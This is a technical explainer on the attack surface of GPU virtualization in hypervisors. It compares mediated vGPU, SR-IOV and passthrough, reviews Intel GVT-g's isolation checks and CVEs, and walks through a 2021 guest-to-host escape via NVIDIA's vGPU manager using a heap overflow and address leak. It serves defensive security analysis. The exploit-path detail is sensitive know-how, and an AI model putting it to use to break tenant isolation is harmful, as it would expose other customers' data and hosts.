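# The attack surface of virtual GPUs, SR-IOV and GPU passthrough in hypervisors

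## Three ways to give a virtual machine a GPU

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units and, on most server cards, its own fast memory. Manufacturers originally designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs now also do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Cloud providers often rent them out as part of a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and isolates them from each other. The physical machine and its privileged software form the host, and each virtual machine is a guest.

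A hypervisor can give a guest a GPU in three ways. With a mediated virtual GPU, host software carries out the privileged operations while the guest accesses other parts of the GPU directly. With SR-IOV (single root I/O virtualization), a hardware standard, the GPU presents itself as several devices, one for each guest. With passthrough, the host assigns the whole card to one guest. The choice affects speed and cost, and it also determines which code and hardware can receive input from a malicious customer. Those parts make up the attack surface, and a flaw in any of them may give the customer access to the host or to other customers.

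### Processors, memory and devices

Intel and AMD processors have supported virtual machines in hardware since 2005. *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (Hetzelt and Buhren, 2017) describes how this works. The hypervisor runs in a privileged host mode and the guest in a guest mode, where most instructions execute directly on the processor. When the guest does something that the hypervisor has marked in advance, the processor leaves guest mode and runs the hypervisor. This switch is called a trap. Memory protection uses two page tables, which are lookup tables for addresses. The guest's operating system keeps one that translates its programs' addresses into "guest-physical" addresses, and the hypervisor keeps another that translates those into real ones. A guest can write anything into its own table but can reach only the memory listed in the hypervisor's table.

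These extensions cover only the processor and memory, so the hypervisor has to provide the devices itself. On Linux, a kernel module called KVM runs the guests, while QEMU, an ordinary program on the host, imitates their disks, network cards and other hardware. Hetzelt and Buhren point to severe bugs in all the common hypervisors that could let a guest break out, so there is some risk even without a GPU.

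A GPU normally sits on PCI Express, the bus that connects cards to a server, and interacts with software through four channels. The first is configuration space, a small, standard block of registers on every PCI Express device. It identifies the device, sets the addresses at which the device's other registers appear, and contains settings such as the one that lets the device start memory transfers. The second channel is MMIO (memory-mapped input/output), in which software reaches those other registers by reading and writing memory addresses. A hypervisor can map a page of these registers into the guest, so that the guest's accesses go straight to the hardware. It can also leave the page unmapped, so that each access traps and host software handles it.

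DMA (direct memory access) lets the GPU read or write system memory without the CPU copying the data. An interrupt is a signal from the device that makes the CPU stop and run a handler, for example when work finishes. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, on the framework Linux uses to hand devices to guests, ranks DMA as by far the most critical of these for security. A device with free access to system memory can read or overwrite the hypervisor.

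The usual defence is the IOMMU, hardware that translates and checks the memory addresses a device uses for DMA. The host writes its tables, and the IOMMU blocks any transfer that the tables do not permit. Many early IOMMUs only helped devices with a limited address range reach all of memory; isolation came later. An IOMMU distinguishes devices by the identifier on each request, so it cannot separate two guests whose transfers carry the same identifier. It also does not check transfers that stay within the card's own memory. How much it protects depends on its settings.

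The GPU also needs a driver. According to *Glider* (2014), a driver loads the GPU firmware (code for processors inside the card that schedule work and manage the card), sets up the GPU's own memory translation, passes commands to the card and handles its interrupts. Writing the GPU's page tables and scheduling its work matter most for isolation. Programs on the GPU use virtual addresses, which the page tables map to physical memory, and Intel's *Memory Views* manual notes that the graphics driver normally sets up this mapping. An entry can point to memory on the card or in the server, so whoever controls the tables controls which memory a GPU program can access, unless there is a further check. For scheduling on NVIDIA GPUs, according to *VUDA* (2026), the kernel driver arranges command queues into groups and lists those ready to run, and a hardware scheduler then switches between the groups.

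### Who controls what

A mediated virtual GPU is a share of a physical GPU. Host software handles its privileged operations, while the guest accesses some resources directly. Jia and Wankhede (2016) present the Linux framework for this in *VFIO Mediated devices*. They designed it for DMA devices without built-in SR-IOV. The host's driver for the physical device registers functions with a common core module, and these functions create the virtual devices and carry out their operations. The guest therefore runs a driver for its virtual GPU, and the host needs the vendor's driver for the physical card.

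According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software User Guide*, the guest driver has direct access to the GPU for performance-critical work and uses a "paravirtualized" interface to the vGPU manager, NVIDIA's host-side software, for everything else. A paravirtualized interface is a set of requests that both guest and host software are written to support, rather than an imitation of real hardware. The manager reserves a fixed part of the card's memory for each virtual GPU until that virtual GPU is destroyed. On an unpartitioned card, the virtual GPUs take turns using the engines, under a scheduling policy set by the host's administrator.

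GPU page tables are the difficult part of mediation because the guest has only guest-physical addresses, and a page-table entry containing one would point the GPU at the wrong memory. Host software must write the entries itself or ensure that something translates them. Jia and Wankhede's framework includes functions that convert a guest's page numbers into the host's and pin the pages so the host can't reuse them during a transfer. *Virtual I/O Internals*, on the community wiki Open-IOV, describes the general trade-off as needing no help from the hardware but requiring the host to have insight into the guest's work. The host gets that insight by running privileged code that interprets data from the guest, and such code is a common source of memory-safety bugs.

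SR-IOV moves much of this work into the card. It is a PCI Express standard that lets one device appear as several, each of which can be assigned to a guest. The host controls the full device, called the physical function, and a guest receives a reduced device, called a virtual function. Microsoft's *Overview of Single Root I/O Virtualization (SR-IOV)* explains that every function has its own requester ID, which an IOMMU uses to tell one guest's traffic from another's. A virtual function also has its own configuration space, though Microsoft's *SR-IOV Virtual Functions (VFs)* notes that a virtual function is not a full PCI Express device.

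The standard does not specify how a GPU divides its memory and computing time. Intel's open-source Xe driver for Linux is one public example of how to do this. The host still runs the vendor's driver for the physical function. With Wajdeczko's change to that driver, in *drm/xe/pf*, the host gives each virtual function a share of address space, card memory, doorbells (registers used to signal new work) and execution contexts, and limits its running time. The host driver sends these details to the GPU firmware, which passes most of them to the guest's driver when that driver starts.

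The guest then writes its own GPU page tables, but its addresses in card memory pass through another table that the host driver sets up, which Intel (2023) calls the Local Memory Translation Table. The table's root has one entry for each virtual function, and its lower levels turn a guest's address into an offset in the physical function's memory (Intel, 2023). This resembles the pair of page tables that protects ordinary memory from guests. The host no longer has to follow the guest's work in detail, but it depends on firmware and hardware that its operator may be unable to inspect. NVIDIA combines the two approaches. For Ampere-generation and later GPUs, it requires both SR-IOV and the IOMMU on servers that run its vGPU manager.

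Passthrough assigns a whole physical GPU to one guest, so guests cannot share the card. On Linux, the administrator detaches the GPU from its host driver and attaches it to VFIO's generic driver. The guest's own driver then controls the GPU, loading the firmware, writing the page tables and setting up the queues for the hardware scheduler. According to NVIDIA, this mode bypasses the vGPU manager, and only the driver inside the virtual machine accesses the GPU. Plain passthrough therefore needs no vendor driver on the host. Servers that link several GPUs through NVIDIA's NVSwitch are a partial exception, because NVIDIA's Fabric Manager service has to configure the links before multi-GPU guests start. Belkhiri and Dagenais (2024), in *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments*, name Google Cloud as a provider that uses passthrough.

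### One copy and one launch

To see the differences, suppose a program copies a buffer of numbers to the GPU and launches a computation on them. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, traced such operations on NVIDIA hardware without virtualization. They modified the kernel driver to pause the program whenever it notified the GPU of new work, then read the commands from memory.

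Preparation comes first. The part of the driver in the operating system's kernel creates a channel, which is a command queue with its own execution state and view of memory. It maps the buffers for the GPU and makes the doorbell register available to the program. The rest happens without the kernel:

1. The driver's other part, which runs inside the program, writes the commands into memory that the GPU can read: copy this buffer, run this computation, then write an agreed value to a given address.
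2. It adds an 8-byte entry to a ring buffer, giving the location and length of those commands, and advances a counter.
3. It writes the channel's number to the doorbell, an MMIO register.
4. The GPU fetches the entry and the commands by DMA. Its copy engine reads the source buffer, also by DMA, and its compute units run the program.
5. The GPU writes the agreed value, and software that finds it there can conclude that the earlier commands have finished.

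After a program writes to the doorbell, no software on the CPU inspects its commands before the GPU runs them. This is safe for an ordinary program because the kernel has already limited what its commands can address. In a guest, the customer controls the kernel, so the limits have to be enforced from outside the guest.

With a mediated virtual GPU, the host helps prepare the guest's work. The hypervisor must correctly handle the trap or message that carries the guest's request. NVIDIA's vGPU manager must check each length, object number and address in it. The kernel's pinning code must accept only pages that belong to this guest, and the host's GPU driver must carry out the resulting privileged operation safely. The guest can then submit its commands directly, and the GPU's command processor and memory translation must keep them within the guest's share. In Intel's GVT-g, an open source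 mediated virtual GPU, submission also goes through a host kernel module, which queues each request and forwards it to the host's graphics driver. The IOMMU checks the final DMA. If all the guests' work leaves the card under one requester ID, the IOMMU can block the GPU's access to the hypervisor's memory but cannot distinguish one guest's transfers from another's.

With SR-IOV, the guest prepares the channel from the resources the host gave it. The card's register logic must confine the guest to its own virtual function, including when the guest rings the doorbell. The firmware must safely handle malformed requests and queue descriptions. The card's additional translation table must block any address outside the guest's share of card memory, while the IOMMU checks the read of the source buffer under that virtual function's own requester ID. The host's physical-function driver need not take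 part in the copy, but it must safely handle any message or fault the guest can direct at it. VFIO and QEMU handle the guest's accesses to configuration space.

With passthrough, the guest's kernel does all the preparation, and no host program examines the copy or the launch. VFIO and QEMU must still control the guest's access to configuration space, the hypervisor's page table must limit which registers the guest can reach, and the IOMMU must check DMA. The GPU's firmware and page tables also perform checks, but these offer the host little protection because they separate programs within the guest from one another and are set up by the guest's own kernel. Only the IOMMU can stop a bad address in a copy command from reaching host memory.

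### What the attacker controls

The attacker here has root (full administrative control) inside a guest, as customers who rent a virtual machine ordinarily do. An attacker with root can replace the guest driver with a program that writes arbitrary values to every register within reach, builds its own commands and sends requests that the vendor's driver would never produce. Checks in the guest driver can therefore prevent accidents but can't stop an attacker. The driver is also fairly easy to study, because customers can run it on their own machines and NVIDIA published the source code of its kernel driver in 2022.

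Much GPU security research assumes an attacker other than a malicious guest. Confidential computing protects a guest from the provider, so the attacker is the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) considers an adversary who can rewrite the GPU's firmware or move the card between guests, which a guest may be unable to do. Container research involves tenants who share one operating system and one GPU driver, with no hypervisor between them. Other attacks require a compromised host process or a malicious physical device. These results can reveal a weak component, but they do not by themselves show that a guest could exploit it.

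On an AI server, GPU memory holds users' prompts, the model's answers and the model's weights, which may have been expensive to train. An attacker who escapes one guest could steal or alter this data for every customer on the machine.

An attack can end in four ways, which call for different remedies. The most serious is host code execution, where the attacker runs code in a host process or the host's kernel. Running code in a well-confined process gives the attacker less than running it in the kernel. The other form of guest-to-host escape is access to host memory without code execution, which an attacker can often turn into code execution.

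In cross-VM access, one guest reads or alters another's data, possibly without touching the host. Di Pietro and Lombardi (2018), in *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security*, distinguish between parallel and serial adversaries. A parallel adversary uses the GPU at the same time as the victim, while a serial one uses it before or after and can look for data left in its memory. Passthrough prevents two guests from using the card at the same time, but a later customer may still receive the same card.

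Access can also be indirect. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. They divided the GPU using Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each tenant separate hardware resources, and found that the partitions still shared the counters that trigger the movement of data into GPU memory. A second leak came from the shared driver, whose delays a spy in one partition could time to identify the language model running in another and estimate the length of its prompt to within 4.6 tokens (word fragments) on average. NVIDIA called the leak coarse-grained and did not regard it as a security issue. The tenants were containers with a common host driver, so the timing result may not apply to virtual machines. A hypervisor would make less difference to the shared counters, because they are part of the hardware.

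In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker stops others from working by hanging the GPU or crashing the host. The harm depends largely on whether guests share the card. A passthrough guest that hangs its own card mostly harms itself, unless the fault spreads to the server. On a shared card, the other guests lose their GPU too. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its vGPU product for AI claims "strong hardware memory and fault isolation" even where guests take turns on the same engines, which covers failures as well as spying.

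Shutting down a guest does not by itself undo changes to the card's firmware or stored settings, so the next customer could receive a GPU that the previous one altered. This concern is greatest with passthrough, because the guest has had the whole card to itself. The provider must be able to return the card to a known state, which is easier if the card accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer.

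Published flaws usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies them publicly, and a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score, which rates their severity from 0 to 10. The score combines how hard the attack is, what access it requires, and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. It is a crude guide to virtual machine escapes. Under CVSS version 3.1, an easy local attack that needs few privileges and has the worst effect on all three properties is rated 7.8 if the assessor judges that the damage stays within one security domain, and 8.8 if it crosses into another. An escape crosses from guest to host, but vendors do not always score it that way. The score also doesn't show where the attacker starts.

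The table below compares the mechanisms in their basic forms. Trusted components are those that must handle a hostile guest's input correctly for isolation to hold.

| | Mediated virtual GPU | SR-IOV | Passthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs a GPU driver** | Guest and host | Guest, for the virtual function; host, for the physical function | Guest only |
| **Who writes the GPU's page tables** | Host software, or the guest subject to translation and checks | Guest; on Intel's Xe, the host adds a table for card memory | Guest |
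| **Who schedules work** | Host software sets the policy; host software or the GPU applies it | GPU firmware or hardware, within limits from the host | GPU hardware and firmware, as the guest's driver configures them |
| **Vendor's driver on the host** | Required | Required for the physical function | Not required |
| **Trusted components** | Hypervisor and its device code; mediating software such as the vGPU manager; page-pinning code; host GPU driver; GPU firmware, command processor and memory translation; IOMMU | Hypervisor, VFIO and QEMU; physical function driver; GPU firmware; the card's register logic and memory translation; IOMMU | Hypervisor, VFIO and QEMU; IOMMU; the card's reset and firmware checks, for the next tenant |

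## Intel GVT-g, a mediated virtual GPU with open source code

GVT-g lets several guests take turns on the GPU built into an Intel processor. Its host software is part of the Linux kernel, so anyone can read the checks that isolate guests from each other. *A Full GPU Virtualization Solution with Mediated Pass-Through* (Tian, Dong and Cowperthwaite, 2014) described the design under the name gVirt. In its tests, guests reached up to 95% of native speed on GPU-heavy work, and the design scaled to seven virtual machines. *Full GPU virtualization in mediated pass-through way* (Wang) dates the first prototype to 2012. The main Linux kernel has included GVT-g since version 4.10, released in 2017.

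### What the guest reaches and what traps

An integrated GPU has no memory of its own, so it uses part of the server's. Software refers to that memory by graphics addresses, which the GPU translates using page tables. One global range of these addresses serves the whole GPU, and each program can also have a private range with its own page tables. The CPU can read and write part of the global range through a window called the aperture.

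A guest writes images and commands directly into its own share of graphics memory. According to the Xen Project's *XenGT*, it can keep queueing commands while another guest is using the GPU. Accesses to registers and PCI configuration space trap to the host, as do changes to GPU page tables and the submission of queued commands. A guest can therefore prepare a long list of commands at full speed and trap only when it submits them.

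GVT-g's host module runs a handler for each register access. The handler may return a stored value, update the host's record of the virtual GPU, or pass the write on to the hardware. Each handler must remain safe whatever values a hostile guest writes, and in whatever order.

### Dividing and translating graphics memory

GVT-g gives each guest a fixed part of the global range. Intel used "address space ballooning", in which the host tells the guest's driver which part it owns and the driver marks the rest as reserved. Without this, the driver would assume that its graphics memory starts at address zero, and the host would have to translate every graphics address in every register and command. With ballooning, the host only has to scan and validate the addresses, according to a comment in the Linux kernel's *i915_vgpu.c*.

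Ballooning depends on the guest's driver, so it does not protect against an attacker who replaces that driver. When Intel submitted the code to Linux in 2014, the graphics developer Tvrtko Ursulin asked what would stop a malicious driver from ignoring its limits. Zhang (2014), in *[PATCH v3 2/8] drm/i915*, replied that the host also checks register accesses and ring buffer commands for illegal addresses.

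Private ranges need a different method, because the guest's page tables for them hold guest-physical addresses. The host builds a second set, the shadow page tables, and the GPU uses only those. For each entry the guest writes, the host confirms that the page belongs to that guest, pins the page and puts its real address in the shadow tables. The host makes the guest's tables read-only so that every change traps and it can update the shadow tables to match. The IOMMU would not catch a wrong page in the shadow tables, because all the guests share one requester ID.

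This is slow for programs that change their tables often. *Boosting GPU Virtualization Performance with Hybrid Shadow Page Tables* (2015) presents a version that sometimes lets the shadow tables differ from the guest's and resynchronizes them later. This version ran up to 13 times faster than gVirt. Delaying the update is safe only if the host finishes rebuilding the shadow tables before the GPU uses them.

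### A command with a forbidden address

Suppose guest A owns the global graphics addresses from 512 MB to 1,024 MB, and guest B owns the next 512 MB. An attacker with root in A builds a command that writes to address 1,200 MB, which belongs to B. The attacker puts the command in A's ring buffer, then advances the register that marks the end of the queued commands, and this register write traps to the hypervisor.

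The host's command scanner checks the new commands one by one. Intel's commands vary in length, so the scanner looks each one up in a table that gives its length and the position of any addresses. It finds the address 1,200 MB, which is outside A's limits, and rejects the work before it reaches the GPU.

The table has to be right for every command. If the scanner uses the wrong length for one command, it starts reading the next from the wrong place and may treat an address as harmless data. In December 2019, the Linux kernel developers corrected a length check for the MI_ATOMIC command after a report from Alex Williamson of Red Hat. That error may only have caused the scanner to reject valid work.

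The check also helps only if the GPU executes the same bytes that the scanner read. If a guest has several virtual processors, one could wait for the scan to finish while another changes an address from a permitted 600 MB to 1,200 MB, after the check but before the GPU fetches the command. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

gVirt closes the gap by copying newly submitted ring buffer commands into memory that the guest can't write, and the GPU runs the copy. Longer blocks of commands sit in separate "batch buffers", to which the ring buffer points. gVirt makes these read-only to the guest before scanning them. Drivers write to the ring buffer constantly, so protecting it in the same way would cause too many traps, but they seldom touch a batch buffer after submitting it. The later Linux code copies the batch buffers it scans as well. Copying has a further advantage, since the hypervisor's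 read-only setting binds the guest's processors but not the GPU, and an earlier GPU command might otherwise rewrite a later one.

In some cases, mechanisms other than the scanner protect B's memory. If the attacker's command uses a private address, 1,200 MB refers to whatever A's shadow tables map there, and the host has already kept B's pages out of those tables. By default, the Linux code does not scan batch buffers that use private addresses, but the GPU itself restricts privileged commands in them. If the attacker uses the CPU to try to reach B's share through the aperture, the hypervisor's page table should block the access because it maps only A's part.

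### Switching between guests

Guests take turns on the GPU engine that handles rendering and computation. At the end of each turn, the host waits for the submitted work to finish, saves the guest's registers and execution state, and loads the next guest's. Tian and colleagues used 16-millisecond turns because each switch took about 700 microseconds, more than a thousand times as long as a switch between programs on a CPU.

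When switching between guests, the host must save and replace every register that affects their work. If it misses one, the next guest may read a leftover value or run under the previous guest's settings. A guest can also submit work that never finishes, which makes the other guests wait until the host resets the engine.

### Disclosed flaws

CVE-2022-3707 is a double free, in which software releases the same block of memory twice. Rapid7's *Red Hat* (2023) places it in split_2MB_gtt_entry, a function in the shadow page-table code. One entry in a guest's table can cover 2 MB. If the host can't map this as a single block, the function splits it into 512 entries of 4 KB and maps the guest's pages one at a time. When one of these mappings failed, the function freed the shadow table, and then its caller freed the table again.

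*CVE-2022-3707 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the effect as a crash that a local user could cause, and scores it 5.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-3707* scores it 5.1. Neither specifies whether this user starts in a guest or on the host. Guest root controls the table entries and so could plausibly reach the faulty code, but a mapping would also have to fail. The crash would deny service to every guest on the machine. Double frees in a kernel sometimes allow code execution too, though neither record reports that for this bug.

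An earlier flaw could have had worse effects. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-11085*, an attacker with access to the virtual GPU might reach other virtual machines' resources, crash the host or corrupt memory to gain privileges. Red Hat scored the flaw 8.8 because it judged that the damage crosses a security boundary. NVD disagreed and scored it 7.8.

Linux 5.0 fixed the flaw by adding a missing range check to the call that a host process uses to map the aperture. QEMU normally makes that call, so an attacker would need control of QEMU or another host process with access to the virtual GPU, and root in the guest alone would not be enough. The flaw would help an attacker who had already broken out of a guest into a confined QEMU process and wanted to reach the kernel or other guests.

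Two more records cover faults in removing debugging files. Red Hat's *Bug 2402211 (CVE-2023-53625)* (2025) concerns removing a virtual GPU, and GCVE's *GHSA-4cf5-x5mg-rrpq* (2025) describes a host crash when GVT-g shuts down after the kernel has deleted the files' parent directory. Someone managing the host triggers these operations, so a guest can't benefit from either fault unless it can cause its own virtual GPU to be removed at the wrong moment.

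### Intel's move to SR-IOV

SR-IOV has replaced GVT-g, according to a support table that Intel last reviewed in May 2026. The table lists GVT-g for sixth- to tenth-generation processors and for the eleventh-generation Rocket Lake. ArchWiki's *Intel GVT-g* excludes the tenth-generation Ice Lake, because Linux's graphics driver never gained GVT-g support for it. Tiger Lake, also eleventh-generation, supports neither GVT-g nor SR-IOV.

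Most Intel processors since the twelfth generation support SR-IOV, including Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake, but Lunar Lake does not. Among discrete graphics cards, Intel supports it on the Arc Pro B-Series and the Data Center GPU Flex Series but not on consumer Arc cards. The February graphics update to the Linux kernel (2026) brought many SR-IOV improvements to Intel's Xe driver. 快科技's *告别独占直通！Nova Lake核显确认支持SR-IOV* (2026) reported in October that Intel was adding support for its upcoming Nova Lake processors to the driver that assigns virtual functions to guests.

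Intel's table gives no reason for the change, but the code's history suggests that firmware scheduling was one. In 2017 the Linux kernel developers stopped GVT-g from loading if the host used GPU firmware to submit work. GVT-g needs to sit between the guest's commands and the hardware, and firmware scheduling takes over that position. Intel's newer GPUs rely on such firmware, and SR-IOV uses it. GVT-g also needed new command tables and register handlers for each GPU design.

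Security may also have been a reason for the switch to SR-IOV. Intel archived its GVT-g repository on October 3, 2024. In a notice reproduced by ArchWiki, Intel said that the project had "known security escapes", without identifying them, and that it would accept no more patches. SR-IOV processors had been on sale for almost three years by then, so the notice does not show that these flaws prompted the switch.

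The main Linux kernel still includes GVT-g, although Intel's repository is no longer active. Nikula (2025), an Intel graphics developer, noted that the last request to merge new GVT-g features was over two years old. Nikula proposed lowering the code's status from "Supported" to "Maintained" and said "Odd Fixes" would be nearly accurate. The kernel log for 2024 and 2025 lists only a few small fixes. In January 2026, developers were still adapting the code to changes elsewhere in the graphics driver. Administrators can therefore still enable GVT-g, which Intel has described as escapable.

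SR-IOV removes the command scanner and shadow page tables from the host, but the host still runs the physical-function driver. Vulners' *EUVD-2026-24860* describes a use-after-free (software using memory it has already released) in the Xe driver's code for restoring a migrated virtual machine. The bug occurs when a host process writes more migration data after a failed restore, so an attacker with root in the guest would first need to control that process or influence the data.

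### Is open mediation code easier to secure?

The best evidence in favour of open source code is that people outside Intel improved GVT-g. Williamson's report led to the corrected length check. Hellwig (2021), in *refactor the i915 GVT support*, reorganized the code and moved almost all of it out of the main graphics driver into a separate module. Google's copy of the source has separate files for the command scanner, page tables, scheduler and register handlers, so a reviewer can go straight to a particular check. An operator can also confirm that a kernel contains a given fix, or write a fix without waiting for Intel.

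Customers of NVIDIA's closed vGPU manager depend much more on the vendor. That may partly change. *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá por* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is bringing vGPU support to its open driver in the main Linux kernel. Some of the support is due in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6.

Years of public access to the code did not make GVT-g safe. Linux lacked the aperture's range check from version 4.10 until 5.0, about two years. Hellwig called the code "a bit of a mess" more than four years after it entered the kernel. Few outsiders know Intel's GPU commands well enough to review the scanner, and attackers can study each published fix to learn how to attack machines that lack it. The archive notice is the strongest evidence against relying on openness, because in it Intel told users that escapes existed but not which code to repair or avoid.

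GVT-g's history supports the claim that open code makes a known flaw easier to verify and repair. Comparing CVE counts would not establish whether open code is also more secure overall, because Linux developers publish CVEs even for crashes during shutdown, which a closed vendor might fix silently, and researchers may look harder at products that large clouds use.

The amount of code a guest can reach probably matters more. For *Glider*, researchers at Rice University moved most of a GPU driver's resource management out of the kernel and left a smaller part there to enforce isolation. On an Intel Ivy Bridge GPU, this cut the trusted code by about 38% and its attack surface by about 90%. Their attacker was a program on a shared operating system, not a guest, but in both cases the hardware must not let untrusted software break isolation with the registers and commands left to it. Commands that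 use Intel's global graphics addresses can break isolation, so GVT-g had to scan them.

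## The 2021 escape through NVIDIA's vGPU manager

NVIDIA's vGPU manager performs many of the same functions as the host module of Intel's GVT-g, but NVIDIA distributes it only as compiled code. Wenxiang Qian of Blade Team, a security research group at Tencent, studied the manager's Linux KVM version. Qian's 2021 Black Hat USA talk, *Another Road Leads to the Host*, showed that an attacker with root in a guest could use the manager to escape and run code on the host as root. The attack used only the kinds of message that a guest's driver normally sends to the manager.

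### From the guest driver to the host kernel

NVIDIA supplies separate driver packages for the host and the guest, both containing a kernel module called nvidia.ko. At the time of the talk, some of the module's source files were public, but the critical logic was not. The host package also contains a program called nvidia-vgpu-mgr and a library it loads, the vGPU plugin. Both are closed-source and run outside the kernel.

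The program runs in the background. When a guest with a virtual GPU starts, the program creates a copy of itself to serve that guest. A request then takes this route:

1. The guest's nvidia.ko puts a message in a ring buffer that the host can read.
2. The plugin copies the message into its own memory, checks it and calls the function that handles that type of request.
3. If the request needs a privileged operation, the function asks the host's nvidia.ko to carry it out. It does this through an ioctl, a system call that sends a command to a driver.
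4. The plugin returns the result to the guest.

The guest submits most GPU work directly to the card, so these messages mainly cover setup and management. They still expose a large attack surface, because the plugin has to interpret whatever the guest sends and some of that data then reaches the host's kernel module. Qian found that almost all of the manager's ioctl calls lead to a closed-source part of that module, the Resource Manager. Both faults described below were in the plugin, but a fault in the Resource Manager could have given an attacker control of the host kernel.

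### VRPC messages

The messages use a protocol called VRPC. RPC stands for "remote procedure call", a way for one program to call a function in another and get back the result. Each message begins with a 32-byte header of eight fields, which include a signature that identifies the message as VRPC, the size of the whole message, and a command number. The layout of the body that follows depends on the command.

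The plugin fetches at most 4,096 bytes per message and reuses one 4,096-byte buffer for all messages. It checks that the message's stated size is between 32 and 4,096 bytes, that the signature is correct, and that it can interpret the message on the current system. It then looks up the command number in a table of handler functions and runs the matching one.

These checks validate very little of the body. For example, one command reports the guest's driver version in a body that contains text fields and their lengths. A message can have an acceptable total size and still give a false length for one of those fields. Only the handler interprets the fields, so each handler has to check them itself. Other handlers create objects, update the GPU's page tables, control DMA or report how busy an engine is. Qian's partial list includes command numbers as high as 60. Every handler is a separate entry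 point for guest-controlled data, and a mistake in a rarely used handler is as useful to an attacker as a mistake in a common one.

Handlers also depend on the effects of earlier messages. Several take handles, which are numbers that identify a client or a device. The guest creates these objects through other commands, so checking that a handle exists does not stop an attacker who creates the object first. A reviewer therefore has to consider sequences of messages as well as single ones.

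When a handler fails, the plugin runs error-reporting code that also reads the guest's message. To test this code, Qian worked out the structure of every message from the compiled plugin and built a fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to other software. The fuzzer found one crash, which NVIDIA had already fixed in a newer version. The message structures were more useful than the crash because they showed what each message did. The lack of source code slowed the research, but an attacker with the host package could have done the same work.

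### An unchecked copy and a leaked address

The first fault was in the handler for DMA control. This handler checks the requested operation and its handles, then allocates a heap buffer whose size depends on the operation. It copies parameters from the guest's message into the buffer, sends them to the host's kernel module and copies the results back.

The copying code did not check that the guest's data would fit in the buffer, which allowed a heap buffer overflow. For example, the handler might allocate the 100 bytes an operation needs, but the message could cause it to copy 300. The message would be far below the 4,096-byte limit and pass the outer checks, and the last 200 bytes would overwrite whatever comes after the buffer.

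The neighbouring memory contained pointers that linked the manager's list of memory regions. When the manager later removed an entry from the list, it followed the altered pointers and wrote to addresses the attacker had chosen, which gave the attacker a way to redirect the program. Qian compared the weakness to one in old memory allocators, the code that hands out heap memory. Modern allocators usually check that neighbouring entries still point to each other before removing one, but the manager kept its own list and didn't make this check.

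The second fault was an information leak in a handler that updates the GPU's page tables. The handler wrote an address from its own stack, the area that holds a function's temporary data, into the message buffer. The plugin reused that buffer for its reply without removing the address, so the guest received it. Qian found the leak by searching the decompiled code for handlers that write pointers into the message buffer, which happened in three places. Building each reply in a clean buffer, with only the fields the guest needs, would avoid this kind of leak.

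The IOMMU could not have stopped either fault, because it checks memory transfers by devices and neither fault required the GPU to make a forbidden one. Despite the DMA handler's name, the overflow was an ordinary copy by the CPU, inside a host process that was allowed to write to its own memory.

### The missing defences

Operating systems make memory errors harder to exploit in several ways. One is address space layout randomization (ASLR), which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can redirect the program doesn't know where to send it.

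Linux randomized the addresses of the manager's plugin, heap and stack, but the main program always loaded at the same address. Qian found that the program turned off randomization for itself, and suggested that this might be for compatibility with old logic in nvidia.ko. An attacker could find useful instructions in the main program without first leaking an address. Each guest's process was also a copy of the same parent, so its memory layout hardly changed between starts, and a leaked address could remain useful after the guest restarted.

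Another common defence makes memory either writable or executable, but never both, so that an attacker who writes data can't run it as code. The manager's stack was both, and Qian could not say why. A guest could use a message to put bytes of its choice on the stack, and the second fault had revealed the stack's address, which made the executable stack more serious.

The third problem was that the manager ran as root, which made the overflow more damaging, though no easier to exploit. Root on the host can normally read the memory of other processes, including the QEMU processes that hold other guests' memory, and can change the host's software. If the manager had been well confined, the attacker would have needed another flaw to do either.

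Fixing these three weaknesses would not have removed the bugs. Even with full randomization and a non-executable stack, the overflow would have corrupted memory, and an attacker with a better leak might still have succeeded. Reducing the manager's privileges would have helped against any technique, but only partly, because the manager needs access to NVIDIA's device files to do its job. Even a confined version could therefore send commands to the host's kernel driver.

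### Disclosure and fixes

Qian reported three vulnerabilities to NVIDIA in February 2021, and NVIDIA fixed them in April. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *AV21-184* (2021) dates NVIDIA's bulletin to April 19. Qian describes CVE-2021-1082 as an out-of-bounds flaw in the vGPU manager, CVE-2021-1084 as an out-of-bounds flaw in both the manager and the guest's kernel driver, and CVE-2021-1087 as an information leak in the manager. Qian does not say in the talk which of the first two was the overflow in the DMA-control handler.

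NVD's *CVE-2021-1084* attributes that flaw to an input length that neither the guest driver nor the plugin validated. The flaw affected vGPU software 12.x before 12.2 and 11.x before 11.4. NVD's *CVE-2021-1087* says the leak could help an attacker bypass ASLR, and lists 8.x before 8.7 as also affected. Cloud providers depend on the host update, because an attacker with root in a guest can keep the old guest driver or replace the updated one.

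The official descriptions understate the danger. NVD lists information disclosure, tampering and denial of service as the possible effects of CVE-2021-1084, and only an ASLR bypass for CVE-2021-1087. Neither entry mentions code execution on the host. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists code execution, but only as a possible effect of the whole bulletin, which also covered NVIDIA's ordinary display drivers. An administrator who judged each entry separately could easily have missed that a leak and an overflow together allowed an escape.

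Qian advised administrators to install updates regularly, restrict the manager with a firewall, run intrusion-prevention software on the host and investigate strange crashes. Qian also suggested that administrators waiting for a patch disable vulnerable handlers that guests rarely use, which removes the entry point. A firewall can stop a compromised manager from contacting other machines, but it does little to protect the manager's host.

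### Which guests could reach the manager

According to Qian, the manager started a process only for guests with a mediated device. A guest with plain passthrough therefore had no plugin to send VRPC messages to and could not use this escape.

A passthrough guest is still exposed if other guests on the same server use vGPU, because an attacker in one of them could take over the host and then reach the passthrough guest. A provider gets the full security benefit of passthrough only on servers where no customer has access to the manager, and preferably where it isn't installed.

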